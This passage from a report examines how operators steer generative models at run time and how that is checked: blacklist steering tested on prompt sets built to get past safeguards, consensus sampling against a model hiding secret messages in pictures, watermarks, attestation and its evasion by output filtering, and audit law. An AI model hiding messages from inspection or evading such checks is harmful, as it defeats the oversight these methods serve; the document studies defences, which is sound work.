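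All these limits depend on an operator controlling access to the model. Someone who downloads the weights can compute the gradients, read the internal states, change the logits and draw as many samples as the hardware allows. An operator can't withdraw that access later, because copies of the weights remain in circulation. Restrictions on a hosted version of the same model then mainly inconvenience people who lack the hardware or skill to run it themselves. Ansari therefore treats models run on private hardware as a gap in what his ratings cover.

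### Steering away from named content

An operator can use steering defensively, to keep unwanted content out of a picture while the model is still generating it. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) does this with frozen models and a blacklist of words or phrases. At every sampling step, the method predicts what the finished picture will look like. CLIP, or a larger model that can answer questions about pictures, then estimates the probability that the predicted picture contains anything on the list. If the probability is above one half, the sampler pushes the unfinished picture away from that content.

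In their main test, on nudity, Tan and colleagues used four collections of prompts assembled to get past safeguards, and a separate detector judged the results. Without steering, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) produced unsafe pictures for 68–95% of the prompts, depending on the collection. Steering with CLIP lowered the range to 10–22%, and steering with the larger model lowered it to 1–12%.

Quality on ordinary prompts barely changed for that model, with FID rising from 20.5 to 20.7 with CLIP and to 21.1 with the larger model. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, steering with CLIP reduced the unsafe share from 57–70% to 14–22%, but FID rose from 29 to 56. Tan and colleagues call this "slightly degraded", which seems to understate a near doubling. Steering also makes honest users wait longer. On the older model, it increased the time per picture from 4.0 seconds to 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with the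 larger model.

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) computes a steering vector for the unwanted concept and subtracts it from the activations of Flux, a newer image generator with 12 billion weights, during generation. The strength of the subtraction depends on how closely the user's prompt relates to the concept, so unrelated prompts are mostly unaffected. On a standard set of 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures, the number of exposed body parts that a detector found fell from 612 to 105. When the method targeted seven categories at once, including violence and self-harm, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 40.6% to 14.0%.

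Average quality scores changed little in either test, but removing a small, ordinary feature was harder. In the test on glasses, 93% of pictures showed a person wearing them before steering, and 52% still did at the strongest setting. That setting also moved the pictures as a group much further from the unsteered ones than weaker settings did.

Both studies give good evidence that an operator can greatly reduce content it has named in advance. This protects against customers and intermediaries who ask for such content, although a sizeable minority of requests still succeed. An operator that wants the content can leave the protection off, and so can anyone with the weights. Konovalova and colleagues recommend their method only for hosted services, because the concept remains in the weights.

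Neither method can correct the gender imbalance in the surgeon portraits. A blacklist can only exclude a concept, not set how often it appears, so blacklisting "man" would push every male portrait toward something else, including the half that belongs in a balanced set.

### Re-balancing toward a reference mix

An operator can use distribution guidance, optimal control or MMD guidance to move a model's outputs toward a mix the operator considers acceptable. This mainly corrects a skew the model acquired in training, and is a weak obstacle to a customer who wants a skewed set. If a model normally draws 90% men, a customer who wants that proportion gets it without discarding any portraits. After re-balancing, the same customer has to generate 1.8 portraits for each one kept.

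The correction can also drift when another setting changes, so an operator that checks the mix at one setting can't assume it holds at another. Image generators have a guidance scale, which determines how strongly the sampler follows the prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) tested two re-balancing methods across a range of scales, and neither kept the share of women at its target. As the scale rose, the prompt increasingly outweighed the correction with Fair Diffusion, while the correction itself grew stronger with Weak Guidance. The StayFair adjustment reduced the average deviation from 5.4% to 3.8% for Fair Diffusion and from 6.6% to 2.9% for Weak Guidance, with comparable image quality.

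Luan and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses their method validate the attribute classifier, check the results across relevant subgroups, and keep ordinary safeguards such as filtering and usage policies. These precautions are sensible, but the researchers don't test whether they would prevent misuse. Someone also has to choose the target distribution, and honest users get unsuitable results when it doesn't fit their request, as happened when people asked Gemini for historical scenes.

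Re-balancing may be most useful here as a way for customers to protect themselves from a steered service. Suppose a service delivers 90% men and a customer wants an even split. The method of Jiang and colleagues keeps all the portraits of women and about one in nine of the men, so the customer has to generate roughly five portraits for each one kept. The customer doesn't need the operator's cooperation or an explanation of the skew. However, this works only for attributes that the customer thinks to check. The selection is designed to preserve the variety within each class, so if the operator has also made all the women look young, they will still look young afterwards.

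### Releasing only what several models agree on

A customer or operator with access to several models can compare them while generating. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed a procedure for risks that no inspection of the output could reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture. It releases an output only if several models would have been reasonably likely to produce it. The user chooses the number of models $k$, the number $s$ assumed to be safe, and a limit of $R$ rounds. Each round has three steps:

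1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a candidate output $y$ from it.
2. Ask every model for the probability it gives to $y$, and sort these probabilities from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Release $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{i}(y)}$$

If no candidate passes in $R$ rounds, the procedure abstains and returns nothing. If only one model assigns a candidate high probability, the candidate's average probability is high but its smallest probabilities are very low, so it rarely passes.

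The guarantee covers any set $U$ of unsafe outputs, even if nobody can say which outputs belong to it. Let $p_{(i)}(U)$ be the models' chances of producing something in $U$, again sorted from the smallest. The chance that the procedure releases something unsafe satisfies

$$q(U) \le R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)$$

This risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, however risky the others are. If two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular hidden message, the risk with ten rounds is at most ten in a million, even if the third model produces the message every time. The user doesn't have to know which two are safe. But if fewer than $s$ models are safe, the bound can be too high to be useful.

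The procedure abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$, where $R$ is the number of rounds and $Z$ is the sum over all outputs of the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. Kalai and colleagues bound this rate when more than half of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap. For three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the rate is at most $0.9^R$. Getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the permitted risk by 44. Two honest language models may have almost no overlap on long texts because each words things differently, and the procedure would then nearly always abstain.

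The image experiment checked the mechanism on 30 prompts. For each prompt, two sources were ordinary samples from the same generator, and a third used that generator to hide an invented credit card number in the picture. The procedure released none of the pictures with a hidden number, but with only 30 prompts the true rate could still be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. Because the two ordinary sources came from the same model, they overlapped perfectly, so the test gives little evidence of how often the procedure would abstain with independently built models.

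Unlike hidden messages, portraits of men are common under honest models. Suppose two models draw men half the time, a third has been steered to 90%, and all three agree about everything else. With $s = 2$, 62.5% of the released portraits show men. Picking one of the three models at random would give 63.3%, so the procedure barely helps. Its guarantee still holds, but it limits the share of all requests that return a man, not the share of released portraits. With one round, the limit is half. Exactly half of requests return a man, and this makes up 62.5% of released portraits because a fifth of requests return nothing. With two rounds, the limit is 100%, so it no longer constrains the output.

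Kalai and colleagues mention a variant that uses only the $s$th smallest probability, which is the median here. In the surgeon example, it would restore the even split, but half of all requests would return nothing after one round. This result depends on the two honest models agreeing exactly, and nobody appears to have tested the variant on a mix. The paper acknowledges that harms measured by "distributional disparities" can't be described as a set of unsafe outputs.

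At best, consensus sampling protects against one bad supplier among several. It can't stop an operator that runs the procedure and then selects among the results. Honest users pay for several models, receive no answer when the procedure abstains, and lose answers that only one model would have produced. The procedure also needs the probability that every model assigns to any given output. Many hosted language models don't provide this, partly because of the access limits above, and it is usually unavailable for whole images from a diffusion model.

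### Marks of origin

Provenance marks are signs in or attached to an output that identify its source. To find the text watermarks described in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a detector counts the tokens that belong to the group favoured by the secret rule. If that group is half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 by chance. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, so it almost certainly carries the watermark.

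As with the surgeons' portraits, checking that a watermark is valid does not reveal the mix of outputs. This is true whether the operator steered the service or a customer selected among its outputs.

Watermarks could still help indirectly, by letting a social media platform identify posts from the same generator and run a population test on them. This would help against customers and intermediaries who flood a platform with ordinary-looking posts, if the provider shares a detector and the posters haven't rewritten the text. It would not help against someone with a downloaded model, who controls the sampler and can leave the watermark out.

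The technique is mature, as SynthID-Text shows, but people who use a model for legitimate writing may not want every text to reveal that.

### Proving which software ran

Attestation helps determine whether a skew came from the weights or from steering at run time, which can't be determined from outputs alone. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the owner's other software. The hardware records which code it has loaded and signs that record with a protected key. A customer or auditor can check the signature and compare the record with what the operator has declared.

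*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) shows how such evidence can extend to a single answer. At start-up, the environment computes a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. It commits to the inputs before computation begins, then signs a statement that ties the output to those inputs, those weights and a fixed system prompt. A verifier supplies a fresh random number for the signature so that an operator can't reuse an old signature.

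For a frozen model, a hash of the weights is not enough, because steering leaves the weights as they were. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposes signing

$$\mathrm{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\,H(\mathcal{I}),\,H(\mathcal{S}),\,H(C),\,t\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash, $\theta$ the weights, $\mathcal{I}$ the policy that adjusts the model at run time, $\mathcal{S}$ the sampler's settings, $C$ the serving code and $t$ the time. A fuller version adds hidden instructions, retrieved documents and changes to the activations. If an operator added a bonus for certain tokens, the hash of the policy would change, and an auditor who knew the declared value would notice. The public would not have to see the policy itself.

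An operator can evade this scheme by filtering outputs after generation. For example, the operator could run an attested, balanced model and discard most of the portraits of women before delivery. Each delivered portrait would still come with genuine evidence of the right weights, prompt and sampler. To prevent this, the attested software would have to include the step that selects which outputs reach the customer.

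Attestation is aimed at operators and intermediaries. It would expose resellers like those that secretly passed Claude requests to another model, because the weights would not match. It does not stop a customer from selecting outputs, or constrain someone who runs a model privately and has no obligation to provide evidence. It also can't show that a declared policy is fair, since an operator that declared a 90/10 gender policy could prove that it followed it.

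Ansari gives the following picture of how ready these techniques are.

| Technique | What it would establish | Readiness in 2026 | Offered with the main hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the serving environment | A stated model ran in a measured environment | About two to three years away | No, though cloud providers rent out the hardware |
| Signed certificate for every output | Which input, weights and environment produced it | Five to ten years away | No |
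| Mathematical proof of inference | The stated computation gave the output, without revealing the weights | Five to ten years away | No |
| Evaluation report | Which test somebody ran and the result | In use | Yes, but unsigned |

Attestation of the serving environment now depends mainly on providers building it into their products, since Nvidia's H100 and B200 processors already support confidential computing. Proofs of inference are further from practical use because, for the largest models, they would slow each answer by orders of magnitude more than a commercial service could accept.

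One person assigned these ratings. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings are best read as informed estimates. Ansari also concludes that none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state that operates the service itself. Such a state may have the strongest reason of any actor to shift the mix of political answers.

### Auditing the whole deployed system

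Camargo argues that an audit covers run-time steering only if it examines what users receive from the deployed system, rather than the model's weights, since the same model may behave differently by region, price tier, type of user or date. He proposes giving authorised auditors the declared run-time policy, attestation that it is in force, and a tamper-evident log of every change. They could then run population tests from outside the system and look inside it for the cause of what they find, which would resolve much of the attribution problem.

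*Attestable Audit* (2026) offers a way to do part of this without revealing a company's weights. An auditing program tests the weights inside a protected environment and issues a certificate linking the result to the weights' hash. The service later runs open-source server code in another protected environment, which reports the hash of the weights it loaded. A customer can then check that the served weights are the ones that passed. The paper's example is a test of resistance to malicious instructions, but the certificate can hold any result, presumably including the gender shares from a population test.

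Such a certificate describes the weights the auditor tested, and steering a frozen model doesn't change its weights. Protection against steering therefore comes from the verifier's ability to inspect the server's code. If the server reads a steering vector or hidden instruction from a separate file, the evidence has to cover that file too.

Outside audits currently depend largely on trust. Ansari finds that AWS, Google and OpenAI offered tools for evaluating models, but none signed the results, and OpenAI planned to shut its evaluation platform on 30 November 2026. An inside audit would give much stronger evidence about an operator than any outside test. Its main drawback for honest users is the loss of privacy if auditors see real conversations, but auditors can reduce that risk by using their own prompts.

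### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, the Digital Services Act and American advertising guidance each cover part of the problem, but none specifically addresses steering the mix of a model's outputs.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An undisclosed slant might count as deceptive, but the harm condition is hard to meet when each person's views shift by a few points. Camargo points out that tiny effects can add up across many users, but he doesn't claim that this makes hidden steering illegal. His argument is also one author's reading, not a court's or a regulator's.

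Article 50, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, though later amendments may have changed the date for some systems. The marking shows where content came from, as a watermark does, so these duties do not address the mix of outputs a model produces.

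The Digital Services Act comes closer, because it requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections. These duties concern the service as a whole, so a political slant spread over millions of individually harmless answers could in principle fall within them. They apply only to services the European Commission has designated, and a chatbot on its own website may not be one. The Act also requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* treats that rule as a model for future duties on chatbots, but explicitly doesn't claim that the rule already covers every kind of run-time steering.

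Advertising law applies most clearly, but only where money is involved. The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides call for disclosure of commercial relationships that could affect how consumers judge a recommendation. If a company paid an operator to have its product recommended in 70% of answers instead of 50%, the reasons for requiring disclosure would be the same as for a paid reviewer. Camargo proposes, as a possible future rule, that users should be able to tell when payment has influenced a system's recommendations, and notes that the exact duties vary by country. This rule would not cover an operator that favoured a product, a party or one gender without being paid.

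To enforce any of these rules against hidden steering, a regulator would also need evidence of what the operator did. Outputs alone can't provide it, so it would have to come from internal records, a whistleblower or attestation.
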